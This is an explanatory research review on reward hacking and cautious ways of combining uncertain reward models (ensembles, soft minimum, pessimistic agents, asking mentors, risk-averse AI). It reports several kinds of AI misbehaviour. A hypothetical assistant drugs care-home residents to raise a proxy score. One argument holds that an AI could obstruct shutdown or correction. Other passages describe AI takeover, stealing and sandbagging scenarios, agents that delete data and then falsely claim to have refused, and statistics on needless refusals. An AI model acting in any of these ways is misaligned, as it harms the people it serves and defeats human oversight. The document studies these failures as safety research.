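With best-of-n sampling and noisy preferences, the true score eventually fell as n grew under the mean, but not under the hard minimum or the variance penalty. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% without noise and up to about 75% with it. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the Goodhart effect, but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

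Disagreement between the five reward models helps explain the difference. When the researchers trained on noisy preferences and maximised the mean score, the variance between the models' scores grew about two and a half times during reinforcement learning, as the language model found answers that some of them scored too highly. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

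Much of the benefit came from using five models rather than one. With the main set of reward models, noisy preferences and best-of-n sampling, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the hard minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. These differences are well within the margin of error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes from the study that the mean is not the only correct way to combine reward models and that each rule guards against different errors.

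Of the three rules, only the variance penalty has an adjustable setting, λ. Hahami and colleagues' result for bell curves gives λ = 1/(2T). The value that worked best with best-of-n sampling, λ = 0.5, is therefore like a soft minimum at T = 1. Coste and colleagues varied λ and found that most reasonable values gave similar results. That is encouraging for anyone choosing a temperature, but the five models were near-copies of one another, unlike rival interpretations of a goal.

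The hard minimum was also unlikely to cause inaction in this experiment, because best-of-n sampling always returns an answer. Even if every answer scores badly under one of the reward models, the system returns the one whose lowest score is highest.

### Errors that every model shares

Reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same language model, pretrained on a large amount of text. To make their ensembles more varied, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each one for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful replies, and summarising news without adding false claims. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each task.

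The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they differed when used to choose answers. On the Reddit and helpfulness tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. This resembles the mouse in the maze, except that the ambiguity here came from random seeds.

Ensembles of five reward models beat single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation and the hard minimum, and found the hard minimum worst overall. This differs from the earlier result, perhaps because they used preferences from human annotators rather than from a larger model. Both studies compared a few fixed rules on particular sets of reward models, so neither can show which rule is best in general.

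No method of combining the scores fixed the errors that all five reward models shared. Models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Models trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained to be helpful overused stock formats. All the reward models gave these outputs high scores, so a soft minimum would have done the same, as it did for cancelling the residents' hospital appointments.

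Eisenstein and colleagues also needed a common baseline for the reward models' scores. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, which show only how much better one answer is than the other. A model could add 100 to its scores for every answer to a particular question and fit the data equally well. If the models in an ensemble had different offsets, the one with the lowest offset would then always supply the minimum. The researchers therefore changed the training so that the two scores in each pair tended to add up to zero.

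Researchers still use the fixed minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents a method that trains a language model directly on preferences and takes the lowest of several reward estimates for each answer.

### Caution when choosing an answer

More recent work adds caution at inference time, when a trained model is answering a question. This takes less compute than retraining and lets researchers try many levels of caution on the same set of answers.

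Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replaced best-of-n sampling with a less greedy procedure. The system calculates a cut-off from the scores of a batch of answers, then accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the cut-off. Raising a setting called β makes the system more cautious, so it picks high-scoring answers less greedily and stays closer to what the language model would normally write.

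They prove that, apart from a constant factor, the system falls short of a good alternative by at most

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers, and C measures how rare good answers are. If a quarter of the language model's answers are right, and the alternative is to give only those, C is 4. The term βC is the loss from too much caution, and ε²/β is the loss from trusting a flawed reward too far. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at β = 0.005, where all three terms equal 0.02 and the total is 0.06. If β is ten times larger or smaller than this, the total rises to about 0.22.

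The experiments used questions with known answers, so accuracy served as the true reward. On primary-school maths problems, raising β improved accuracy when the reward model was weak. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, compared with answering once, for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Both methods could use up to 8,192 answers per question.

| Size of reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | Cautious method |
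|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.61 | 0.87 |
| 2 billion | 4.10 | 5.61 |
| 3 billion | 12.12 | 12.03 |
| 7 billion | 13.12 | 12.44 |

Caution helped most with the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison slightly favours the cautious method, because the researchers used the best β they found for each case but did not choose n for best-of-n in the same way. On harder maths and science questions, the cautious method often scored a few points higher, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

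### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this method is too conservative because it holds back every unusual answer, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. They instead estimate uncertainty separately for each answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the system lowers the answer's score. Like the Lavaland robot that measured rewards from its training map, this system favors what is familiar.

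The researchers tested it on the same type of primary-school problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 answers per question. They varied the penalty's weight from 0, which is ordinary best-of-n sampling, to 1, where the reward has no effect.

| Weight on the penalty | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
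| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Without the penalty, accuracy rose at first and then fell by almost eight percentage points as the system considered more answers. With a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy barely fell. The best setting was between the extremes, as the argument for a soft minimum would suggest, but it was close to the cautious end, and the most cautious setting performed only slightly worse.

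On harder problems, using the penalty alone worked best, because the reward model was so misleading that giving it any weight lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on the primary-school problems and then applied it to BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With 512 answers per question to choose from, the reward model alone picked a correct answer 1.7% of the time. Combining it with the penalty raised this to 11.0%, and using only the penalty raised it to 22.1%.

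Familiarity may be an unusually good guide to correctness in these tests. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place and put a short, correct, properly formatted answer first. Familiar-looking answers to school maths problems are often correct, so a system that avoids unusual answers loses little. Avoiding the unusual would hurt performance in a task where the best action is new.

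### Which studies vary the softness?

Several other recent studies soften the selection itself, so that the system spreads its choice over several good answers instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tunes how strongly the system favours high scores and reports significantly better results than ordinary best-of-n sampling. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that an intermediate setting works best in a simplified mathematical model. With 50 answers, choosing almost at random wastes the reward's information, and choosing too greedily amplifies its errors.

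*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots. As the system considered more possible actions, it increasingly chose ones whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers then fixed the number of actions at 75 and varied the selection from uniformly random to fully greedy, with 600 episodes at each setting. They measured usefulness and harm separately, by recording how often the robot finished its task safely and how often it broke a constraint.

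Some of these papers call their setting a temperature, but unlike T, it controls how widely the choice is spread across options, not how the candidates' scores are combined. If the care-home assistant scored its options by their weighted average and chose each with a probability proportional to exp(score), it would still put mood drugs in the food about 77% of the time, because no candidate has a veto. Spreading the choice helps when most high-scoring options are acceptable and a few are overrated.

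| Study | What the researchers could adjust | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Nothing in the rules | Fixed rules, with one objective rescaled from 0.01 to 100 times |
| Coste and colleagues | Variance penalty | Several values of λ, beside a fixed mean and minimum |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Nothing in the rules | Fixed mean, median, minimum and mean minus standard deviation |
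| Huang and colleagues | How greedily the system selects answers | A range of β |
| Yu and colleagues | Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Six weights from 0 to 1 |
| *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* | How greedily the system selects answers | A range of selection temperatures |
| *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* | How greedily the system selects actions | From random to fully greedy |

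Only the variance penalty adjusts how several rewards combine into one, as T does in a soft minimum. A direct test of T would give an agent several candidate rewards, one of them correct, and measure the true reward as T is raised from near zero. The agent would also need the option to do nothing, so that the results could show inaction.

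## How could the temperature be set, and can asking for help replace it?

The experiments so far do not show which temperature works best, so a designer has to choose one on other grounds. In the care home, any T between about 0.6 and 31 leads the assistant to introduce the new activity schedule and leave the mood drugs alone, but a designer cannot work out that range from the training examples.

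### Limiting the loss under one candidate

One method starts from the largest loss L that the designer will accept under a candidate of weight p, and turns the veto threshold around:

T = L / log(1/p)

Suppose the managers decide that residents may lose at most 1 point under C (control over their day), which has a weight of one third. This sets T to 0.91. At that temperature, the schedule's soft minimum is 0.29, which is higher than the token gesture's 0.1, and the drugs' soft minimum is about −11.

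The assistant may reject an option even if its loss is below the limit. If the managers set the limit at 0.6, T falls to 0.55 and the assistant goes back to the token gesture, although the schedule loses only 0.5 under C. They would have to set the limit at about 0.65 or more to get the schedule.

An unlikely but important candidate can also require a lower T for every decision. If the designer adds a health candidate with a weight of 1% and wants to limit its loss to 1 point as well, T has to be 0.22, and the assistant rejects the schedule again. Multiplying the health scores by 4.2 and leaving T at 0.91 gives the same protection without that side effect.

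This method requires the designer to know how bad a point of loss is under each candidate, and roughly how plausible each candidate is. A tenfold error in the weight is serious but not ruinous. If C gets a thirtieth instead of a third, its limit rises from 1 point to 3.1. Unfamiliar situations cause a worse problem, because the limit applies to predicted losses. If the assistant has never seen anyone on these drugs and predicts a loss of 0.5 under C instead of 12, the drugs' soft minimum is 0.50 at T = 0.91, and the assistant uses them.

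### Limiting the cost of caution

Alternatively, the designer can set a limit on how much average reward to give up, and use the lowest temperature that stays within it. The table shows the result in the care home, with and without the drugs as an option.

| Average reward the designer will give up | Lowest T with the drugs available | Lowest T without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 31 (drugs) | About 0.6 (schedule) |
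| 1 | About 31 (drugs) | Near zero (token gesture) |
| 2 | About 0.6 (schedule) | Near zero (token gesture) |

A seemingly sensible budget of half a point makes the assistant drug the residents, because the drugs have the highest average, 2.67, and every other option falls more than half a point below it. The method works only if the designer can trust the average, which is least reliable for unfamiliar options. It does less damage if the designer sets T using familiar options and then keeps it fixed. With a half-point budget, T is then about 0.6, and the assistant still rejects the drugs when they become available.

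Operations researchers have studied the same trade-off in planning problems. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) gives the example of choosing the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit, when each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its stated weight. An older method assumed that every item was as heavy as it could be. Bertsimas and Sim added a setting, Γ, for how many items may be at their heaviest. At Γ = 0 the plan ignores the uncertainty, and at Γ = 200 it assumes the full worst case.

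Full protection reduced the value of the load by 5.5%. With Γ at about 37, the reduction was only 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57%. Most of the safety therefore cost less than a third of the full price. This works because some items turn out heavy and others light, so the errors partly cancel. If n uncertain weights vary independently and symmetrically, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most

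exp( −Γ² / (2n) )

To bring this down to 1%, Γ has to be about 3√n, which is 43 items out of 200 but only 429 out of 20,000.

A designer could draw up the same kind of table of trade-offs for T, but without the reassuring probabilities, because those depend on errors being independent. If a faulty scale had understated all 200 weights, a plan that allowed for only 37 heavy items would fail. Uncertainty about a goal is more like the faulty scale, because the errors don't cancel. If C is what people want, every change that reduces residents' control does harm.

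### Testing on cases with known answers

A designer can also try several temperatures on situations where people know the right answer. The test needs situations in which the candidates disagree. A, B and C agree about familiar situations, so every T would pass a test on those.

Suppose the managers rule in advance that the schedule is worth having and the drugs are unacceptable. Those rulings narrow T to between 0.6 and 31. But they are also evidence about the candidates, since A and B both gave the drugs a score of 10. The designer should first use the rulings to correct the weights or the candidates, after which the choice of T may make little difference.

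Testing makes more sense with other goals whose true reward is already known. The designer could take twenty such goals, train several candidates for each on a narrow set of examples, and find the temperature that does best overall. This assumes that the new goal is ambiguous in a similar way and has scores on a similar scale. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the best level of caution was different on harder problems, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

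Quantilisation, a different kind of caution, makes it clearer how far a test result applies. The system picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions people ordinarily take. Suppose tests show that a reward is wrong by 0.1 points on average across those actions. If the system picks from the best tenth, its average error can't exceed 1 point, even if all the errors are in that tenth. Picking from the best hundredth raises the limit to 10 points. Quantilisation controls how greedily the system chooses and does not set T. It also rules out anything people would never do, which excludes the drugs but also most inventions.

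### A temperature that varies

The temperature could instead change with the evidence, though evidence about which candidate is right is no reason to change it, because that evidence already changes the weights. For instance, if residents' comments make C less plausible, C's weight falls, which raises its veto threshold. Raising T as well would count the comments twice.

Evidence about how far to trust the scores is a better reason to change T. The assistant could use T = 1 for routine decisions and T = 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. It would then reject the drugs by a wide margin, but it would also reject the schedule if no home had tried one like it. The designer would need a reliable measure of familiarity, and a harmful plan can consist of routine steps, such as cancelling every hospital appointment one at a time. Changing T can also make the assistant abandon a plan halfway.

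Some rules vary the temperature implicitly. In Hansen and Sargent's rule, an adversary chooses the weights but must keep them within a fixed KL divergence of the originals. With a limit of 0.1, the adversary chooses the same weights as a soft minimum would at T = 2.3 for the schedule and at T = 24 for the drugs. The equivalent temperature rises with the size of the disagreement, so the rule is more lenient when more is at stake.

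### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

If the designer chooses a cautious setting with any of these methods, the assistant may do nothing useful. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can instead hand the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a computer policy already known to be safe.

The agent is uncertain about world-models. Each one predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any action, given everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent goes through the following procedure:

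1. It updates the probability of each world-model from what it has observed. It does the same for a set of mentor-models, which are guesses about how the mentor behaves.
2. It keeps the most probable world-models, just enough of them to cover more than a share β of its belief.
3. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these models, counting later rewards for less, and selects the policy for which this figure is highest. The figure is its pessimistic value.
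4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn if both were right.
5. It defers to the mentor if that amount beats its pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it acts for itself.

For example, suppose the pessimistic value is 0.4 and the random draw gives an estimate of 0.7 for what the mentor would earn. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers 15% of the time.

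World-models include rewards, so two of them can match on everything so far and still differ on what is rewarded, just as candidate rewards can. The reward might be whatever number an operator types on a keyboard in one model, and how satisfied the operators are in another. Seizing the keyboard scores well in the first model and badly in the second, so an agent that keeps both models leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally, and it works only if β is high enough to keep the second model, whereas a soft minimum has no such cut-off.

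Cohen and Hutter prove three main results. In the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's. The probability of deferring falls towards zero. The third is the safety result mentioned earlier, about events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause such an event is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the initial weight of the true world-model μ. The proof uses a twin of that model, which is identical until the event E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The twin's initial weight is c_E times that of the true model. Nothing the agent sees before the event can tell the two apart, so their relative weights stay the same until then. As long as β is high enough to keep the twin among the models the agent considers, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent picks a plan with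 a better worst case, or defers if there isn't one. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even recognise it as bad.

The required β can be very close to 1. If the true model starts with a weight of 1% and the twin with a thousandth of that, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999, and at 0.95 the formula gives no guarantee. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first helps, because the observations raise the true model's weight. If they raise it to 50%, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

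The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are both among the agent's models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The set of models must also include the twin, so a program with limited time and memory must be able to detect the event. Even then, updating beliefs over such a large set of models is intractable, and Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only when the set is very simple. They hope that approximations will keep some of its safety.

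The safety result depends on whether something has happened before, regardless of whether it is good or bad. If a previous manager drugged the food in a home, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent drugging residents, because there is a precedent. A sufficiently pessimistic agent also leaves it to the mentor to introduce a home's first activity schedule.

The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time at any β. Cohen and Hutter suspect that people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those.

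### What the mentor replaces

With a mentor, a cautious agent can ask for help instead of doing nothing. If winter arrives and the care-home assistant can't decide whether to turn on the heating, it asks a nurse, who turns it on, so the rooms no longer go cold just because one candidate reward function penalizes locking the windows.

This also makes a low temperature less harmful. Suppose the manager would introduce the activity schedule, and the designer uses the manager's choice as the baseline. Relative to that baseline, doing nothing scores −2, −1 and 0.5, and drugging the food scores 8, 9 and −11.5. Even a hard minimum now selects the schedule. But if the manager would drug the food, the assistant treats that as the baseline and tends to keep doing it.

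The agent could learn by experiment instead, but some experiments could destroy it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that explore enough to guarantee nearly optimal behaviour eventually in any computable environment. For any given event, including its own destruction, such an agent is certain either to cause it or to lose the ability to cause it, unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever. A mentor who already knows which experiments to avoid can explore more safely.

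Questions take up mentors' time, though. If the assistant makes 1,000 decisions a day and each question takes a nurse two minutes, asking about all of them takes 33 hours of work a day, while asking about 2% takes 40 minutes. A question about a resident who has just fallen can't wait, so the assistant still needs a rule for acting before a nurse answers. If that rule uses a soft minimum, the choice of T matters again.

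Mentors also make mistakes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might not recognise that a complicated plan leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to come up with that plan. It is therefore safer for the agent to ask a nurse "What would you do?" than to ask her to approve a forty-step plan.

### Avoiding irreversible harm

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes these guarantees more precise. It starts from a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. However clever the agent is, it needs prior knowledge or help to tell which is which.

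Their agent compares each new situation with those in which it has already asked the mentor. It takes its planned action if the mentor took that action in a sufficiently similar situation, though it occasionally asks anyway to improve its predictions. Otherwise it asks and copies the answer. The agent never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor, which suits a care-home assistant that may never find out how it scored. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of decisions it asks about shrink towards zero.

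The share of decisions on which the agent asks for help can shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of questions over N decisions grows roughly as N to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, a million decisions require about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10. The agent also has to measure the similarity between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

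In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent cautious by changing what it believes is possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Suppose it expects 0.9 from carrying on as before, and a new plan offers 1 with some chance of −L forever. With L = 100, it refuses the plan if that chance is above about one in a thousand, and with L = 10, if it is above about one in 110. L therefore controls caution in a similar way to T. The agent maximises a plain average, much as Armstrong recommends, and its caution comes from the possibilities included in that average.

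This agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can predict is −1 or lower. It also hands over at random times to learn from the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time, and that its own policy is very unlikely to cause a simple kind of event before a mentor has. The mechanism is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's, and the proofs include a rate of learning, but this agent too is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly.

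The random handovers become rare only slowly. Under the schedule in the proof, the chance of starting one is 1% at the millionth step. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, a handover at that point lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is still in control about 70% of the time. After a billion steps, the mentor is in control about 26% of the time.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor. At each step it can either do nothing, which always scores zero, or follow an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. It knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that similar situations give similar rewards. The agent acts only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and stops acting in any part of that region where the results are bad. This distance grows with the logarithm of the number of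 decisions, from 6.9 for a thousand to 13.8 for a million, because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a mistake.

If most situations fall within that distance, the agent's average shortfall shrinks towards zero. If they are all far away, no method can guarantee this, because acting might earn 1 every time or cause a disaster, and the agent can't learn which by doing nothing. A cautious agent then misses every benefit it could have had, and only outside help or better prior knowledge would change that.

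### Knowing when to ask

An agent also has to know when to ask. The unanimity condition suggests a rule, which *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turned into a test for language models. If one action is acceptable under every reading of the request, the model should take it. If each reading has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, it should ask. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest change that would make it possible. For instance, a group choosing a flat may have left one preference unstated, but the model doesn't need to ask about it if the same flat is best either way.

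OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.57% of 4,320 such tasks. Of its 321 failures, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. In a separate set of paired tasks, where only one task in each pair called for a question or a change, it got both right in 76.67% of pairs. Specifying the required answer format raised this to 98.33%. Much of the unnecessary caution therefore came from how the researchers worded the request, which a developer can easily fix.

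In longer tasks with real tools, agents often fail to ask when they should. *AgentAbstain*, a 2026 benchmark, found that some agents take an irreversible action first and then claim to have refused. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, and 75% of those actions were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Telling an agent to ask whenever it notices a risk would have prevented few of these actions.

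Asking only when the candidates disagree has a similar gap. Cancelling the residents' hospital appointments scores 3 under A, B and C, so the care-home assistant would not ask. A rule based on novelty could catch this, since no one has ever cancelled all the appointments at once, but only if the assistant checks the whole plan rather than each cancellation separately.

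## Could cautious agents compete with less cautious ones?

A cautious agent can keep up with a less cautious one on work where the candidate rewards agree, but it tends to fall behind where they disagree. Its caution may lead it to earn less reward on ordinary tasks, miss rare but very large opportunities, and lose influence to agents that take more risks.

### Ordinary tasks

Caution doesn't reduce the care-home assistant's reward when every candidate agrees, as they might about ordering more tea. They disagree more about the new activity schedule, which scores 2 under reported happiness (A), 1 under smiling (B) and −0.5 under control over the day (C). At T = 1 the assistant still introduces the schedule. If the loss under C were more than about 0.79, the assistant would choose the token gesture instead. At that threshold, the gesture scores 0.1, while the schedule averages about 0.74 across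 the three candidates.

How much an assistant loses overall by being cautious depends on how often the candidates disagree. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions and earns 1 point for each one on which the candidates agree. When they disagree, it chooses between something like the schedule, which averages 0.83 points, and a token gesture worth 0.1. If the candidates disagree on 20 decisions, an assistant using the hard minimum earns 982 points on average, while one that maximises the average earns about 997, only 1.5% more. If they disagree on half the decisions, the cautious assistant earns 40% less than the other.

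These figures leave out the mood drugs. In a home where the assistant maximises the average and drugs the food, reported happiness is 10, compared with 2 in a home that introduces the schedule. Families who choose a home by its satisfaction survey will prefer the first home, even if residents really want control over their day. Competition rewards what customers can observe, which is also a proxy for what residents want.

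### Large opportunities

The gain the assistant gives up by rejecting a plan has no upper limit. At T = 1, a loss of 2 under C exceeds C's veto threshold, so the assistant rejects a plan with that loss whether the gain under A and B is 10 or 10 million.

Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in the comments on Armstrong's 2019 proposal for dealing with the Goodhart effect. An AI that never resolves its uncertainty about values will keep spending resources on things that people might value but don't. If it controlled much of the universe, the waste could be astronomical. People could avoid most of that waste by shutting the AI down early and replacing it with one that knew what they wanted, but Dai argued that the AI's safety would then depend mostly on their ability to shut it down. Without that ability, the AI might obstruct people who were trying to work out their own values, because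 they would want to change its goal once they succeeded.

Armstrong replied that the uncertainty would never fully go away, because some of it is vagueness in the concepts themselves and would remain even for someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. He was also working on ways to identify people's actual values. Once those methods reached their limits, he argued, people could accept a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising a single candidate for those values. He thought this loss acceptable if human values have diminishing returns, or if maximising the wrong goal would probably be disastrous.

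An invented example shows how much these two conditions matter. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources equally between ten candidate rewards, as it might at a low temperature. If value is proportional to resources, the true reward gets 10 points instead of the 100 it would get with all the resources. If value starts at zero for one unit and rises by one point with each tenfold increase in resources, the true reward gets 1 point instead of 2. Diminishing returns therefore cut the loss from 90% to 50%.

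Suppose again that value is proportional to resources, and that one candidate is 50% likely to be right. If a mistake only wastes the resources, giving that candidate all of them earns 50 points on average, compared with 10 for the equal split. The equal split is better only if a mistake does more than 80 points of damage.

Neither condition resolves Dai's point about shutdown. Diminishing returns make waste less serious but don't make an AI accept correction. Armstrong said his proposal was not a design for an AI that accepts correction. Whether a soft minimum leads an agent to block the removal of a mistaken candidate depends on the baseline, so the designer still has to solve that problem separately.

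### Influence

People who are content with modest gains might lose out to someone who is not. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano describes a world where an AI with the wrong goals controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could expect to keep their 99%. If they split into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI.

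Caution breaks this symmetry because a cautious group won't copy every strategy that works. If the 99 groups' resources grow by 5% a year and the AI's grow by 10%, the AI overtakes all the groups combined after about 99 years. If the AI's resources grow by 50% a year, it takes about 13 years.

Risk-takers as a group can end up with more resources than cautious agents even if nearly all of the risk-takers are ruined. Imagine 1,024 agents that each start with one unit of resources and gamble everything once a year, with an even chance of tripling it or losing it all. After ten years, on average one agent is left, and any survivor has 59,049 units. Another 1,024 agents whose resources grew safely by 5% a year would have about 1,670 units between them. There is a 37% chance that no gambler survives, but a single survivor would have 35 times as much as all the cautious agents together.

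That result assumes each gambler succeeds or fails independently of the others. If they all depended on the same coin toss each year, the chance that any survived would be about one in a thousand, and the cautious agents would almost certainly end up with everything. The cautious agents would not have this advantage if the gamblers' failure also destroyed everyone else.

### Caution about resources

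*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that cautious AI systems could still be useful, though it concerns a different kind of caution. It recommends training AI systems to be averse to risk in resources such as money and computing power. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

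The aim is to make cooperation attractive to an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. Suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world, and a 51% chance of receiving what its developers promise it for cooperating. An AI that cared only about its expected resources would demand most of the universe, but one with the preferences in Forethought's main example would accept $394.

An AI with those preferences values wealth w at 1 − exp(−αw), where α is 0.01 per dollar. It ranks gambles exactly as a soft minimum with T = $100 would, but it averages over the amounts of money it might end up with, not over candidate rewards. An assistant could be very cautious about money and still be certain that its goal was reported happiness. If it also knew exactly what the mood drugs would do, it would see no gamble in using them and would drug the residents.

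Forethought argues that this caution need not make an AI less useful, because it applies only to the AI's own resources. Most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, and their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Developers could pay an AI in a similar way. Payment might also persuade an AI with the wrong goals to stop underperforming on purpose.

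The temperature still has to be high enough. At temperatures below about $14, an AI would be so averse to risk that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

Critics of the proposal reply that ambitious work requires risk, because an AI trying to make advanced AI safe, or to negotiate a slowdown in AI development, may have to gamble some resources to obtain more. They also doubt that payment can produce good work when nobody can judge its quality. And they warn that an AI with hidden goals might become too cautious to do anything, including accepting a deal. Forethought suggests paying for hard-to-judge work later, once people can evaluate it. It also concedes that a cautious AI might disobey instructions that greatly increase a small risk of catastrophe.

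The hedge fund example is less useful to a designer who uses a soft minimum over candidate rewards. An employer can reward a trader for being bold with the fund's money without changing the trader's personal caution. A soft minimum applies caution to the goal the agent pursues on people's behalf, so making the agent bolder means changing the temperature, the candidates or their weights.

Such caution could cost a business money when it faces repeated gambles. Consider a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. At T = $100, its soft minimum is about −$36, so the agent refuses. It also refuses a hundred independent tosses, which would earn $5,000 on average with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. Forethought regards this consistency as an advantage, because an AI can't reason its way out of caution by considering the long run. But a company that managed its money this way would still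 fall behind one that accepted the bets.

Training this kind of caution into a model seems to do little damage to its general abilities. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a written description of a risk-averse character and trained them to behave accordingly. Average scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models'. But a knowledge test has few questions on which caution could lower the score. One of the four models was too cautious every time on gambles close to the point where the agent should be indifferent.

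### Needless refusals

Chat assistants sometimes refuse harmless requests, so they already show how users react to too much caution. These refusals come from safety training and separate filters that block suspicious requests, not from a soft minimum, but developers face a similar tradeoff between preventing harm and being useful.

Refusals are uncommon in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three models on 100,000 real chat prompts, some of which may have deserved a refusal. Models refuse more often when harmless prompts are designed to look dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15.2% to 45.2% on one set of such prompts. Across all the tests in that paper, about half of the refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came from a filter that stopped the prompt before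 it reached the model. The filter stopped 794 prompts, 517 of which were labelled harmless.

Reducing needless refusals may also make an assistant less safe. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 between how safely models handled harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless borderline ones. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts.

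Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated whether refusals drive users away by comparing what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after the same model answered an almost identical one. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. It had no clear effect for the rest.

This puts some commercial pressure on developers, but how much depends on how often their models refuse. If a model refuses 3% of requests and each refusal lowers continued use by 10 percentage points, the overall loss is 0.3 points. At a refusal rate of 30%, it would be 3 points. Some users also complain publicly. In *I used to love Claude*, a column for Android Authority, Grush (2026) writes that Claude increasingly mistakes innocent questions for nefarious ones. Grush had been considering a switch to Google's Gemini,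 though mainly because it was better value.

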